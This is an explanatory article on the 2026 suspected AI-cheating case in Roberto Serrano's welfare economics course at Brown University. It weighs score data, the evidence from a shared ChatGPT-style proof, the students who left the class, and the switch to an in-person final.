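# The 2026 AI cheating case in Roberto Serrano's economics class at Brown University

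## The course, its exams and the December 2025 shooting

In March 2026, students in an advanced economics course at Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island, averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm exam. Their professor, Roberto Serrano, suspected that most of them had cheated with generative artificial intelligence (AI). He moved the final exam into a classroom, where the average was 48.6. He and Brown's administrators have since disagreed publicly over how to investigate what happened. Svrluga (2026) reported both averages in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, published in The Washington Post.

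### What ECON 1170 teaches

The course is ECON 1170, "Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory". Brown describes it in the course bulletin as advanced microeconomic theory for undergraduates. It builds on the intermediate microeconomics course and uses more formal mathematics. Students have to "understand and produce logical proofs".

Welfare economics is about how to judge economic outcomes. "Welfare" here means how well off people are, not state benefits. The basic standard is efficiency. An outcome is efficient if no feasible change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. In *BPR Interviews*, a series in the student magazine Brown Political Review, Serrano compared efficiency to producing as big a pie as possible. How to divide the pie is a further question, which economists can also treat mathematically.

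The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a central result in the field, is that a competitive market reaches an efficient outcome under certain assumptions. The proof is short in the simplest case, where people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose that, after trading, some other division of the same goods would leave one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must be getting goods they could not afford at market prices, since otherwise they would have bought them. Everybody else must be getting goods worth at least what they spent, since otherwise they could have bought those goods and had money left over for more. So the new division costs more in total than the old one. But both divisions contain the same goods at the same prices and must cost the same, which is a contradiction, so no such division exists.

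The proof assumes, among other things, that people care only about the goods they consume. If a neighbor's purchases also affect them, for example through smoke or noise, somebody can gain without getting more expensive goods, and the first step of the proof fails. Economists call such side effects externalities. ECON 1170 covers them along with other market failures, such as public goods and deals in which one side knows more than the other.

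The second part of the course covers social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Majority voting can fail to produce a winner with as few as three voters. Suppose the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

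Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, shows that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If the rule ranks one option above another whenever all members do, and ranks any two options based only on how the members rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one member's preferences always prevail.

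A claim like this covers every conceivable rule, so no number of examples can establish it, which is why exams in the course ask for proofs. It also makes it possible to write questions that students cannot answer by repeating their notes. Pascual (2026), in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, an article for the Spanish newspaper El País, described how Serrano did this for the 2026 midterm. He changed some of the assumptions in models that the class had studied, then asked students to show whether certain statements were true or false under the new ones. A student who had memorized the theorem about markets, for example, would be stuck if an externality appeared in the question, while one who understood the proof could find the step that no longer worked. (The example is a textbook case, and not one of Serrano's questions.)

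According to Pascual, the course tends to attract few students, but very good ones. Serrano had never had more than 30 at a time, and sometimes had only eight.

### Roberto Serrano

Serrano, who is from Madrid, studied economics at the Complutense University there and finished a doctorate at Harvard in 1992. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he joined Brown that September, became a full professor in 1997 and chaired the economics department from 2010 to 2014. By the time of the midterm, he had taught ECON 1170 for nearly two decades. He and Allan Feldman co-wrote a textbook with the same title as the course.

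Serrano's field is game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In *Roberto Serrano, winner of the King of Spain Prize in Economics*, a profile for Spain's central bank, Alberola singled out his work on mechanism design, the problem of writing rules so that people who each pursue their own interest still end up with a good result for everybody. Serrano studied what happens to such rules when the people under them are not fully rational or have different expectations. He and the Nobel laureate Robert Aumann also developed an index of how risky a gamble is. In 2024 Serrano won the King of Spain Prize, which goes every two years to a Spanish or Latin American economist.

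An exam is itself a set of rules for people with their own interests. Gioino (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that cheating on an exam is the sort of behavior game theorists analyze.

Serrano has been blind since he was 17, when a retinal disease took his sight within months. At university in Madrid he still took notes by hand. Every afternoon his father helped him decipher them so he could copy them out in Braille, including formulas his father did not understand. At Harvard he taped the lectures, and his classmates organized teams of volunteers to record papers for him. He told Pascual that he regards blindness as "one more restriction that I have to deal with", the way economists think of anyone as doing the best they can within limits.

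Serrano goes over his notes right before class and then teaches from memory, while an assistant writes on the whiteboard and handles the slides. He prepares the exercises and tutors students himself. Alberola mentions that Serrano has won several teaching awards from Brown and was on a 2012 list of the 300 best professors in the United States.

In the Brown Political Review interview, which took place before the case, Serrano described a lecture he had given on the digital revolution. One danger, he said, was that "some people may start to think that they don't need to think anymore." He also told the magazine that he advised students not to study for his exams the day before, partly because it would not help them much, but mainly because he wanted them to learn the material properly.

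### How a closed-book exam works at home

In previous years Serrano's students took their ECON 1170 exams in person. In-person exams are usually proctored, meaning that somebody watches the students while they work in a room for a fixed time. Students complete a take-home exam unsupervised, wherever they like, over a much longer period.

Serrano's take-home exam was closed-book, so students could not use notes, books or any outside help, including AI. Some take-home exams are open-book, which means students may consult whatever they want and the professor writes the questions accordingly. A closed-book rule is fairly easy to enforce in a proctored exam, because a proctor can see a textbook or a phone on a desk, but a professor has to trust students to follow it at home.

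Students signed an academic integrity pledge when they took the midterm, Svrluga reported. Such a pledge reminds students of the rules and removes the excuse of not knowing them, but it doesn't show the professor who kept it.

Professors accepted the risk because the format let them ask harder questions. In a timed exam, a proof has to be short enough for a good student to find under pressure, and one false start can use up most of the time. With practically unlimited time, students can try an approach, see it fail and try another. Serrano told Pascual it was "a very nice kind of exam" because it let him see how far students could go. Pascual adds that closed-book take-home exams have something of a tradition in the Ivy League, the group of eight elite private universities that includes Brown. Serrano had never given one at Brown.

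The risk of cheating had also grown. A student who wanted to cheat on a take-home proof used to need a person able to work it out or a source that contained the answer, which was hard to find when a professor had altered the assumptions of a model. Svrluga recalls that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, some educators doubted that such programs could solve difficult math problems, but by 2026 the programs could. The long, unsupervised period that made harder questions possible now also gave students plenty of time to put those questions to a chatbot, which would need only minutes to answer them.

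### The shooting and the change of format

On Saturday, December 13, 2025, during final exams, a gunman opened fire in a first-floor classroom of Brown's engineering and physics building. He killed two people and wounded nine, according to *Police search Brown University after shooter kills 2 and wounds 9* (Kruesi, McDermott and Durkin Richer, Associated Press, 2025). Pascual describes the gunman as a 48-year-old former doctoral student.

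The two who died were Ella Cook, a sophomore from Alabama, and MukhammadAziz Umurzokov, who was in his first semester (Sarnoff and Deliso, 2025, *'Both were brilliant and beloved'*, ABC News). Both were in a study group preparing for an economics final, according to WBUR's *What we know about the 2 people killed in the Brown shooting* (2025). Engineering exams were also going on in the building, according to the Associated Press report. In Ocean State Media's *2 dead, 9 wounded in shooting at Brown University*, a Brown professor confirmed that the gunman had attacked a study session for her economics class. Pascual identifies her as Rachel Friedberg, a colleague of Serrano's, and the class as introductory economics.

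Brown canceled the remaining fall exams, classes and assignments and sent students home (Bloomberg, *Brown University, Reeling From Shooting, Sends Students Home*, 2025). The spring semester began a little over a month after the attack. On February 7, 2026, less than four weeks before the ECON 1170 midterm, the Brown community gathered for a memorial service for Cook and Umurzokov, which Brown University (2026) described as part of a continuing recovery.

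Two of the nine wounded were students in Serrano's class. Their lives were in danger for weeks, but both survived. Serrano had also met Cook, who came to his office the week of the shooting to introduce herself. She told him that she planned to take his intermediate microeconomics course and asked for advice on a joint degree program in economics and mathematics. They talked for quite a while. Two days after the shooting, he learned from the published names that she had been killed.

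These details come from Serrano's interviews with Pascual and Gioino, whose accounts differ on only one point. Gioino's opening lines read as if Cook had been one of Serrano's students, but in Pascual's fuller account she was only planning to take a class with him.

Serrano told Pascual that he was "in a really bad place mentally for a while", and that during this time he thought of letting students take their exams at home to make life a little easier for them. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, reported that quite a few students had described anxiety about being in a classroom, and that Serrano considered the take-home format "appropriate" for that reason. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), a blog post, reprints long passages of that article. Serrano had already given the same reason in April, two months before the story reached the international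 press, in *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams*, an article in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald.

Reporters differ on how many take-home exams Serrano promised. The Brown Daily Herald described a take-home format for "the first midterm", and Gioino also mentions only a midterm. Pascual writes that Serrano had decided on take-home exams for both the midterm and the final, and Svrluga writes that the syllabus made this clear. The second version is more likely. Svrluga is the only one of the four to refer to the syllabus, and the two narrower accounts do not rule out a take-home final, since they describe the one exam that students had taken at home. The difference matters because, if the syllabus promised both, students could sign up expecting to pass ECON 1170 without taking a supervised exam. Serrano suspects that this is why 86 of them enrolled.

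## The March midterm and the signs of AI use

Eighty-six students took the ECON 1170 midterm on March 5, 2026, about three times the usual enrollment. Their average score was 96 out of 100, and 40 of them got a perfect 100. The median, meaning the score in the middle of the class, was 98, according to The Brown Daily Herald. (Pascual gives the number of students as 86 in one passage and 89 in another. The lower figure is right, since 59 students later took the final and 27 did not.)

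Because Serrano had altered the models from class, students first had to decide whether each statement was true and needed a proof, or false and could be refuted with a single counterexample. A student who guesses wrong can spend hours trying to prove a false statement.

### The scores

Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald in April that midterm averages in the course had historically ranged from 65 to 85. In later interviews he gave a range of 65 to 80, which also appears in Gioino's article. Svrluga wrote that past averages ran from the 60s to the 80s, which fits the wider range better. The difference matters little, because 96 is 11 points above 85, the highest of these figures.

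The weaker half of the class also did well, averaging about 92, which is higher than the whole class's average in any previous year. An overall average of 96 means that the 86 students lost roughly 344 points in total. Forty students had perfect scores and the median was 98, so the top 43 lost almost none of those points and the other 43 lost about eight each on average.

"I immediately knew that something was fishy," Serrano told The Chronicle of Higher Education, in an interview quoted in The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026).

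The results are not fully comparable with those from earlier years, when students took a timed exam in person. Unlimited time should raise anyone's score, though Serrano says he made the questions harder because of it. For honest work to explain the result, the extra time would have had to make up nearly all of the 15 to 35 points that the average student used to lose, and on a harder exam. Serrano's claim that the exam was harder is his own judgment, but he had taught the course for nearly two decades and was in a good position to make it.

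The size of the class makes the average even more surprising. When a course suddenly triples in size, the newcomers are unlikely to be better prepared than the small group who would have taken it anyway, so the average should fall if it moves at all. Serrano suspects that the promise of take-home exams drew the extra students. That would not mean they signed up to cheat, since take-home exams also appeal to honest students who work slowly or who were afraid to sit in a classroom that spring.

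The scores don't show what kind of help students had, even if honest work cannot explain them. A friend or a chatbot could have raised the average. Notes could have too, though probably by less on questions like these. Serrano and his graders had to read the students' answers to learn more.

### The proof that ChatGPT also wrote

The graders noticed unusual passages in some answers, so they ran the exam questions through ChatGPT and compared the results. One question had what Serrano called a "very simple, direct proof", but ChatGPT produced a "very convoluted contradiction argument" instead. Gioino reports that the same reasoning appeared in dozens of exams. Inside Higher Ed, as reprinted by Why Evolution Is True, quotes Serrano describing ChatGPT's answers as "kind of correct, but very off".

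In a direct proof, you start from what the question lets you assume and reason step by step to the conclusion. In a proof by contradiction, you assume that the conclusion is false and show that this leads to something impossible. Both methods are valid. A small example shows how a grader can nonetheless find one of them strange. (It is an illustration, and not a question from Serrano's exam.)

The example uses two conditions from social choice theory, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Each is a requirement on a rule that turns the preferences of a group's members into a group ranking:

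- **Weak Pareto condition:** if every member prefers option x to option y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Strong Pareto condition:** if at least one member prefers x to y, and no member prefers y to x, the group ranks x above y.

The weak condition is one of the assumptions in Arrow's theorem. The strong condition also applies when some members are indifferent between x and y. An exam could ask students to prove that any rule satisfying the strong condition also satisfies the weak one.

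Suppose every member prefers x to y. Then at least one member prefers x to y, and no member prefers y to x. By the strong condition, the group ranks x above y, as the weak condition requires.

*Proof by contradiction.* Suppose some rule satisfies the strong condition but violates the weak one. Then there are options x and y such that every member prefers x to y, but the group does not rank x above y. By the strong condition, either no member prefers x to y, or some member prefers y to x. The first case is impossible because the group has at least one member, who prefers x to y. The second is impossible because every member prefers x to y, so none prefers y to x. Therefore, no such rule exists.

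The longer proof is correct and deserves full marks, but it is needlessly indirect. The student assumes the opposite of the claim, splits the problem into cases, and rules them out with the same facts that would have proved the claim in three lines. A single answer like this would be a minor oddity, but dozens with the same detour need an explanation.

A student could have used proof by contradiction without AI. The standard proof that competitive markets are efficient works this way, and a nervous student might well try the same method on a question that didn't need it. Students who had practiced with ChatGPT before the exam could also have picked up some of its methods. It is harder to explain innocently why so many students made the same unnecessary argument that ChatGPT produced.

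The strength of this evidence depends on how often a student working alone would come up with the argument. If, for illustration, one student in 20 would, graders could expect to find it in about four exams in a class of 86. If the students worked independently, the chance of finding it in two dozen or more would then be less than one in a billion. Nobody knows the true rate, and the lectures or the textbook could have led students to the same argument. But Serrano, who gave the lectures and co-wrote the textbook, thought the direct proof was the obvious one.

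For a single student, the same evidence is weaker. Suppose that 30 students copied the argument from ChatGPT, and that one in 20 of the other 56 thought of it unaided. Graders would then find it in about 33 exams, including about three honest ones. They could be almost certain that cheating was widespread and still not know which three students to leave alone. (How many students really cheated is a separate question, and the final exam bears on it.)

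The argument's presence on an exam also doesn't show how the student got it. The student could have copied it from a friend who had used ChatGPT. That would still break the rules, but it would be a different offense from the one in the headlines.

A short, direct proof doesn't clear a student either. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different proofs on different attempts, and other companies' chatbots may answer differently. A student who got a neat proof from a chatbot would show no sign of it on this question. Neither Gioino nor Svrluga says which version of ChatGPT the graders used or how many times they ran each question. Dozens of students could have received the convoluted argument separately if ChatGPT produced it nearly every time. Students are more likely to have shared the answer if ChatGPT produced it only occasionally.

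The graders compared the exams with an AI-generated answer to the same question and found similarities in both reasoning and style. This was a better test than AI-detection software, which judges a text by its general features.

Other economists at Brown had noticed similar signs in homework. Sylvia Kuo told The Brown Daily Herald that she had seen "weird answers" that reached a solution but used terminology that didn't match what she had taught. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson described "perfect performance" on homework from students who then did poorly on tests. These observations make Serrano's interpretation more plausible, since students elsewhere in the department seemed to be using AI on unsupervised work, but they aren't evidence about what his own students did in March.

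### Identical exams

Serrano also found that students who often studied together had turned in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. The Brown Daily Herald reported this in April, but Pascual, Gioino and Svrluga, who brought the story to a wider public that summer, left it out and wrote about AI. The finding deserved more attention because it suggests that some students worked together, which they could have done with or without a chatbot.

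The lost points matter because correct answers to a proof question often look alike. If the shortest proof has three lines, two honest students may write nearly the same three. Mistakes are more revealing because there are many more ways to get a proof wrong than right, so teachers who suspect copying have long looked for shared errors.

Losing points on the same question, however, is weaker evidence than making the same mistake. If two students each lose points on one of five equally hard questions, it will be the same question a fifth of the time by chance, and more often if one question is harder than the rest. Study partners also learn the same methods and share misunderstandings, so their honest exams should be more alike than those of two strangers.

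If Serrano meant "absolutely identical" literally, study habits cannot explain the match, because two people who understand a proof in the same way still write it in different words. Two students who separately asked ChatGPT the same question would probably get different wording too. The most likely explanation for a word-for-word match is that one student's answer, whether a person or an AI wrote it, ended up in the other's exam. If he meant only that the arguments and scores matched, an innocent explanation is more plausible for any one pair.

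Identical exams are therefore better evidence about particular students than the shared proof is, because they connect specific people, and a professor can ask those students to explain the match. But the match alone doesn't show who copied from whom, or whether both students knew about the copying.

### What AI could do with such questions

The signs of AI use would make sense only if ChatGPT could answer the exam. A few years earlier, it would have struggled. *Midterm Comments* (Mahmoody and Evans, 2023) includes an attempt by Anthropic's chatbot Claude at a University of Virginia computer science midterm. The course staff gave one of its proofs 7 out of 10. Claude had chosen the right strategy but had trouble with the construction that the proof depended on.

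By early 2026 the best models did much better on harder material. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. They took the problems from sources such as graduate textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams, and rephrased them all so that a model could not simply recognize a familiar text. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which required complete logic and allowed only small gaps in presentation.

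Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4% of the problems, with an average score of 0.91. GPT-5 Pro, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, passed 76.8% and averaged 0.84. Both models were slightly old by the midterm, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro to succeed GPT-5 Pro.

An average of 0.84 is lower than the 96 out of 100 that Serrano's class scored, but the two figures are compatible. Many *QEDBENCH* problems were at graduate level, while ECON 1170 is an undergraduate course and at least one question on its midterm had a very simple proof. *QEDBENCH* also graded only a model's first complete answer, and gave a zero if the model repeatedly failed to produce one. A student at home could ask again, try another chatbot, or fix an error before turning in the exam.

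The models' performance varied by subject. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. GPT-5 Pro's average fell to 0.72 in discrete mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models had the most trouble when they had to construct something new, such as a counterexample.

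Some questions about social choice require that. For example, to refute the claim that the weak Pareto condition implies the strong one, a student could describe a dictatorship in which the dictator is indifferent between x and y while everybody else prefers x. The rule satisfies the weak condition, because the dictator prefers x whenever everybody does. But it violates the strong condition, because it produces a tie when the condition requires the group to rank x above y. This example is in many textbooks, so a chatbot would easily produce it. Refuting a false statement about a model that Serrano had just altered would have been harder for it.

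*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is closer to the subject of the course than *QEDBENCH*, which doesn't cover economics. Akimitsu tested 38 models in their default settings on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, on topics including externalities and competitive equilibrium. On average the models got 59% right, and the best got 83%. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to the problems, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but the answers looked as orderly as before, and their conclusions still followed from the reasoning given.

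These problems required several steps of derivation to reach a specific answer, such as a number or a formula, so they were a different kind of test from Serrano's. The average also includes weak models that few students would choose for an important exam. The results still suggest that pasting questions into a random chatbot was not a reliable way to get a perfect score in economics, even in the summer of 2026. Students who used AI for the midterm must have had a good model, manageable questions or enough understanding to catch the errors.

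Researchers were using AI for more ambitious work by then. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes how to produce new results in economic theory with Claude Opus 4.8, using an OpenAI model as a hostile checker. According to the paper, models could carry out a derivation and sketch a proof, but they also invented things and took shortcuts, and their most polished output was the least verified. This is a serious problem for a researcher, but less so for a student whose professor has already made sure that every question has an answer.

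AI's speed adds to the temptation to cheat. Laurent Lessard, a Northeastern University engineering professor who served on a task force on AI and assessment, told Svrluga that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours.

Serrano's graders noticed signs of AI use because ChatGPT had missed the short proof. If it had found that proof, dozens of students could have turned in the answer Serrano was hoping for, and the graders may not have such a clue next time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports strong results for AI on difficult proof competitions and compares how clearly the models write. Human judges of solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, consistently found the proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 easier to follow than those by other models. Some of the others left out important details or made the argument hard to find in long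 paragraphs.

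## The switch to an in-person final, and who left the class

After the grading, Serrano had strong evidence that many students had cheated, but he couldn't say exactly which ones. He said he would not fail students for cheating, according to Why Evolution Is True. Instead he moved the final exam into a classroom and told students that what happened to their midterm grades would depend on how the class did on it.

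### What Serrano told the class

In a written message to his students, quoted by Inside Higher Ed and reprinted in Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026), Serrano said he was not declaring the midterm void "for now" and would give the class "a chance to prove me wrong." If the distribution of scores on the final was roughly similar to the midterm's, he would count the midterm. Otherwise, "which is of course what I expect to happen," he would void it and "reweigh the final accordingly."

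A distribution shows how many students got each score. Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response* (2026), which summarizes Serrano's op-ed for The Free Press, mentions only a comparison with the average final score. The distinction between the distribution and the average didn't matter in the end, because the average fell by almost half. But students deciding whether to stay didn't know that yet, and the message gave no number for what counted as "roughly similar."

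Legal Insurrection's *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (2026) quotes a more generous version of the terms from the local news site GoLocalProv, in which students could keep their midterm grades but had to take the final in person. Serrano's own message is the better source, because GoLocalProv's version leaves out the condition. The omission makes the later departures look stranger than they were, since a student with a guaranteed 100 would have had a good reason to stay.

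Serrano also spoke to the students in class. When Gioino asked how they had reacted, Serrano answered "silence" and added that he thought most of the cheaters weren't there. The silence is weak evidence either way, because few people would confess to cheating in front of a lecture hall, and an honest student had no way to prove that a take-home exam was their own work.

None of the reports gives an exact date for the announcement. Gioino places it in the class session after the grading, and by April The Brown Daily Herald had reported the return to in-person exams. The final was in May, so students probably had several weeks to study for it or leave the class.

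### The 27 leavers

Eighteen students dropped the course, and nine more stayed enrolled but did not take the final, according to the Inside Higher Ed article. Gioino and Svrluga write that all 27 dropped, while Pascual writes that 27 did not show up for the exam. Inside Higher Ed's breakdown is the most precise, but every account gives the same total, which matches the difference between the 86 students who took the midterm and the 59 who took the final.

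It matters a little whether a student dropped the course or just didn't show up, because dropping is a deliberate decision. Some of the nine who didn't show up may also have decided to leave, but others could have been ill or given up on the course for reasons unconnected to the midterm.

The departures were also more gradual than some retellings suggest. In an interview quoted by The College Fix, Serrano told The Chronicle of Higher Education that there was "a consistent flow of students dropping the class" between March and May. One would expect this pattern if students tried to prepare for a supervised exam and gave up at different points, but also if some of them left for ordinary reasons, such as too much work in other courses.

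A few of the 59 students who took the final had effectively left the class. Serrano said in the same interview that "quite a few" students came, signed the exam and handed it in blank. Inside Higher Ed reported only three zeros. Since a blank exam should earn a zero, "quite a few" probably means three at most.

### Who had the perfect scores

Twenty-two of the 27 students who left had scored 100 on the midterm, according to Serrano, who has given the same figure to several reporters and in his op-ed. Forty students in the whole class had perfect scores, so the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

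| | Scored 100 on the midterm | Scored below 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not take the final | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Took the final | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| Total | 40 | 46 | 86 |

Of the students who left the class, 81% had perfect scores, compared with 31% of those who stayed. The class lost 55% of the students with perfect scores and 11% of the others.

The odds that a leaver had a perfect midterm score were 22 to 5, or 4.4, compared with 18 to 41, or about 0.44, for those who stayed. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio, a common measure of such a gap, of about 10. If leaving had nothing to do with midterm scores, the ratio should be close to 1, and 12 or 13 of the leavers should have had perfect scores. The chance of 22 or more would be about 1 in 94,000.

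The exact ratio is uncertain because only five leavers had lower scores. If 20 leavers, rather than 22, had scored 100, it would fall to under 6. That would still be a large gap, and in the opposite direction from the usual one. Students generally drop a course because they are doing badly in it, and those who had earned 100 on a hard exam would have had the least reason to fear the next one.

Nobody has reported how many of the 22 students with perfect scores dropped the course and how many were absent from the exam. But at least 13 of the 18 who dropped must have had perfect scores, even if all nine absent students did too. So the pattern doesn't depend on students who may simply have missed the exam.

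### Innocent reasons for leaving

The most obvious innocent reason for leaving is the anxiety about classrooms that had led Serrano to offer take-home exams. Brown had canceled the rest of the fall exams after the attack, so the May finals were the first regular exam period since then. Some students may have been unable to face a three-hour exam in a room full of people.

Anxiety about an in-person final could explain why some students left, but not why so many of them had perfect scores. It should affect students who scored 93 about as much as those who scored 100. If it had caused most of the departures, the scores of the students who left would have looked more like those of the rest of the class.

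The mid-semester change of terms has a similar problem as an explanation for the departures. Students had enrolled under a syllabus that promised take-home exams, and some may have left because they felt that Serrano had broken that promise. Those with perfect scores had the most to lose if he voided the midterm, but only slightly more than the others. The 46 students below 100 averaged about 92 or 93, so a perfect score was worth only seven or eight points more on an exam that made up at most half of the course grade. The gap would matter more if Serrano graded on a curve. Many economics classes at Brown do, with 30 or 40% of students getting an A, as one student told The Brown Daily Herald, but it isn't clear that ECON 1170 did.

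A better innocent explanation is that some honest students work slowly and enrolled because the exams were take-home. They could have scored 100 and still had good reason to dread a timed final. Unlike anxiety, this would make perfect scorers more likely than others to leave. It probably explains a few of the 22, but it could explain most of them only if around 20 students could write flawless proofs at home yet expected to do so badly in a classroom that they preferred to leave the course.

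The law professor Matthew Sag, in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, calls the case "a natural experiment". In a strict natural experiment, an outside event sorts people into groups for reasons unrelated to the result. The shooting changed the exam format, but students then chose whether to enroll in a course with that format, and later whether to stay when it changed back. Both choices make the groups harder to compare, though the choice to stay or leave is also informative in itself.

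### The announcement as a screening device

Economists call it "screening" when one side offers the other a choice that reveals information only the other side has. In the standard example, an insurer can't easily tell careful drivers from reckless ones, but it can offer a cheaper policy that makes drivers pay more of the cost of each accident. Careful drivers tend to choose it because they expect few accidents, while reckless drivers tend to avoid it, so the insurer learns from their choices what it could not have learned by asking.

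Serrano's announcement worked in much the same way. Suppose two students each scored 100 on the midterm. The first understands the material and expects about 80 on a supervised final, while the second relied on a chatbot and expects about 20. With a take-home final, both would have stayed, and Serrano could not have told them apart. With a supervised one, the first student can still expect a decent grade, even without the midterm, but the second will probably fail. Both would lose the same credit and weeks of work by dropping the course, so only the second has a strong reason to leave.

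This is an interpretation of the announcement's effect, not of Serrano's intent. He presented the announcement as a chance for the class to prove him wrong. The biologist PZ Myers comes closer to this interpretation in his Pharyngula post *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026), where he writes that Serrano "decided to test his students." Serrano's research includes designing rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't, so he would at least have recognized the effect.

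The in-person final was a crude screen for cheaters. Leaving the class showed that students expected a poor result or didn't want to take the exam, but not how they had earned their midterm scores. An honest student who panicked under time pressure would also have left. The screen could also miss students who had cheated in March but then learned the material, or who stayed and hoped for the best. Of the 40 perfect scorers, 18 took the final. Gioino, Pascual and Svrluga quote no student who left, so it is unknown how many of the other 22 had cheated.

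The departures also affected the comparison Serrano had promised to make. If most of the students who left expected to fail, their absence raised the average on the final and gave the rest of the class a better chance of keeping their midterm grades. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan made the same point about the published scores in a post reproduced on Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that the results came after 27 students had "bailed", so "the reality is even worse."

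### Voiding the midterm

Svrluga reports that the average on the final was 48.6 and that Serrano told the class he was voiding the midterm. It is less clear how much the final then counted. Pascual writes that it was originally worth 50% of the course grade, and both he and Gioino write that only the final would count if the distributions didn't match. But in his message, Serrano wrote only that he would reweigh the final. Weekly exercises seem to have counted too, because Pascual lists their removal from the grade as a change for the following year.

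Most likely, the midterm's weight moved to the final and the exercises' weight stayed the same. If the midterm had been worth 30% and the exercises 20%, for example, the final would have gone from 50% to 80%. With those weights, a student who scored 98 on the midterm, 30 on the final and 90 on the exercises would have ended with about 62 if the midterm counted and 42 if it didn't, which could easily decide whether they passed.

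Myers called Serrano's offer a "phony deal". When Myers gave his own exams online during the pandemic, scores shot up, and he knew they would fall again once students returned to the classroom. He argued that Serrano should have known this too. The objection has some force, because the course's midterm averages had never been above 85 in earlier years. If an entirely honest class had averaged 75 on the final, a normal result for ECON 1170, it would still have been 21 points short of the midterm average. On a strict reading, the class could hardly have met the terms.

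The average on the final had not fallen below 65 in any previous year, according to Inside Higher Ed, and this year's average was about 16 points below that. Serrano would have had to void the midterm on almost any reading of "roughly similar". He had also told students plainly what he expected to happen, so the deal was poor for them but not deceptive.

Honest students have a more serious complaint, because Serrano compared the class as a whole and nobody could save their own midterm grade by doing well on the final. Suppose a student worked alone at home and scored 92 on the midterm, 70 on the final, and 90 on the exercises. With the weights above, that student's grade would have dropped from about 81 to 74 because of what other students had done.

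One reply is that keeping the midterm would also have harmed honest students, particularly if Serrano graded on a curve, because an honest 92 was well below the median of 98. Another is that Serrano could void the midterm without accusing anyone of misconduct, and doing so replaced a score he couldn't trust with one he could. Students who did equally well on both exams lost nothing. The top score on the final was 95, and Svrluga reports that the student who earned it had also scored 95 on the midterm.

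Serrano could have let the midterm count for students whose midterm and final scores were close, but this would have helped very little, because counting two nearly equal scores gives almost the same grade as counting one. The honest students who lost the most were those who had done much better at home than in the classroom, and their scores looked just like the cheaters' scores.

Short oral tests alongside written exams, which commenters on Slashdot proposed, might have helped. Serrano could have asked students to explain their own midterm proofs. At ten minutes each, testing 86 students would have taken a little over 14 hours. Students who understood their proofs would have had a chance to keep their grades, even if they did badly under time pressure in May.

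## What the final's scores prove, and what else could explain them

Fifty-nine students took the three-hour final in May and averaged 48.6 out of 100. Nineteen of them failed it, and therefore the course, Serrano told The Chronicle of Higher Education in an interview quoted by The College Fix. They failed even though Serrano lowered the pass mark from his usual 50 to 40, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. TechSpot also reports that the final counted for 80% of the course grade after he voided the midterm.

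A few very low scores don't explain the low average. Leaving out the three zeros raises it only to 51.2. Even the 40 students who passed probably averaged less than 65, which was the lowest average of any earlier class on the final. They could have averaged 65 only if the 16 students who failed with scores above zero averaged below 17.

Much of the argument depends on that figure of 65. TechSpot and a chart in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) report it, but both rely on Inside Higher Ed, which got its data from Serrano. Neither lists the yearly averages, so they don't show how often an earlier class came close to the minimum.

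Reporters say little about the conditions in the exam room. Gioino calls the final "in-person", The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* adds that it was proctored, and The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026) describes an "in-person written" format. None of them says that students wrote by hand, though that is the usual way to do proofs under supervision. If some students had laptops, or a second phone in the bathroom, they may have cheated on the final too. That would have raised the average, so the gap between the two exams would have been even larger if nobody had cheated on the final.

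### A chart with two dots per student

In July, Inside Higher Ed published a chart of the midterm and final scores for each of the 59 students, without their names. The data visualization site FlowingData credits the chart to the reporter Emma Whitford. The Decoder notes that nearly all the midterm scores lie between 85 and 100. The final scores range from 0 to 95, and most students' scores dropped by more than 30 points.

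Only two students scored within 10% of their midterm score on the final, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. One was the top scorer, who had 95.5 on the March midterm and 95 on the May final. The other had the lowest midterm score on the chart, 55, and was the only student to improve, scoring 59 on the final, ten points above the average.

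Three students fell from 100 on the midterm to 0 on the final in May. They were probably the students who Serrano said had signed their exams and handed them in blank. If so, 25 of the 40 students with perfect midterms answered no questions on the final, since another 22 had left the class before it.

The midterm average of 96 includes the students who later left, so it isn't quite comparable with the final's 48.6. If the five leavers who scored below 100 were typical of everyone who did, the 59 students who stayed had averaged about 95 on the midterm. Their average therefore fell by about 46 points between March and May.

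### Luck and the midterm's ceiling

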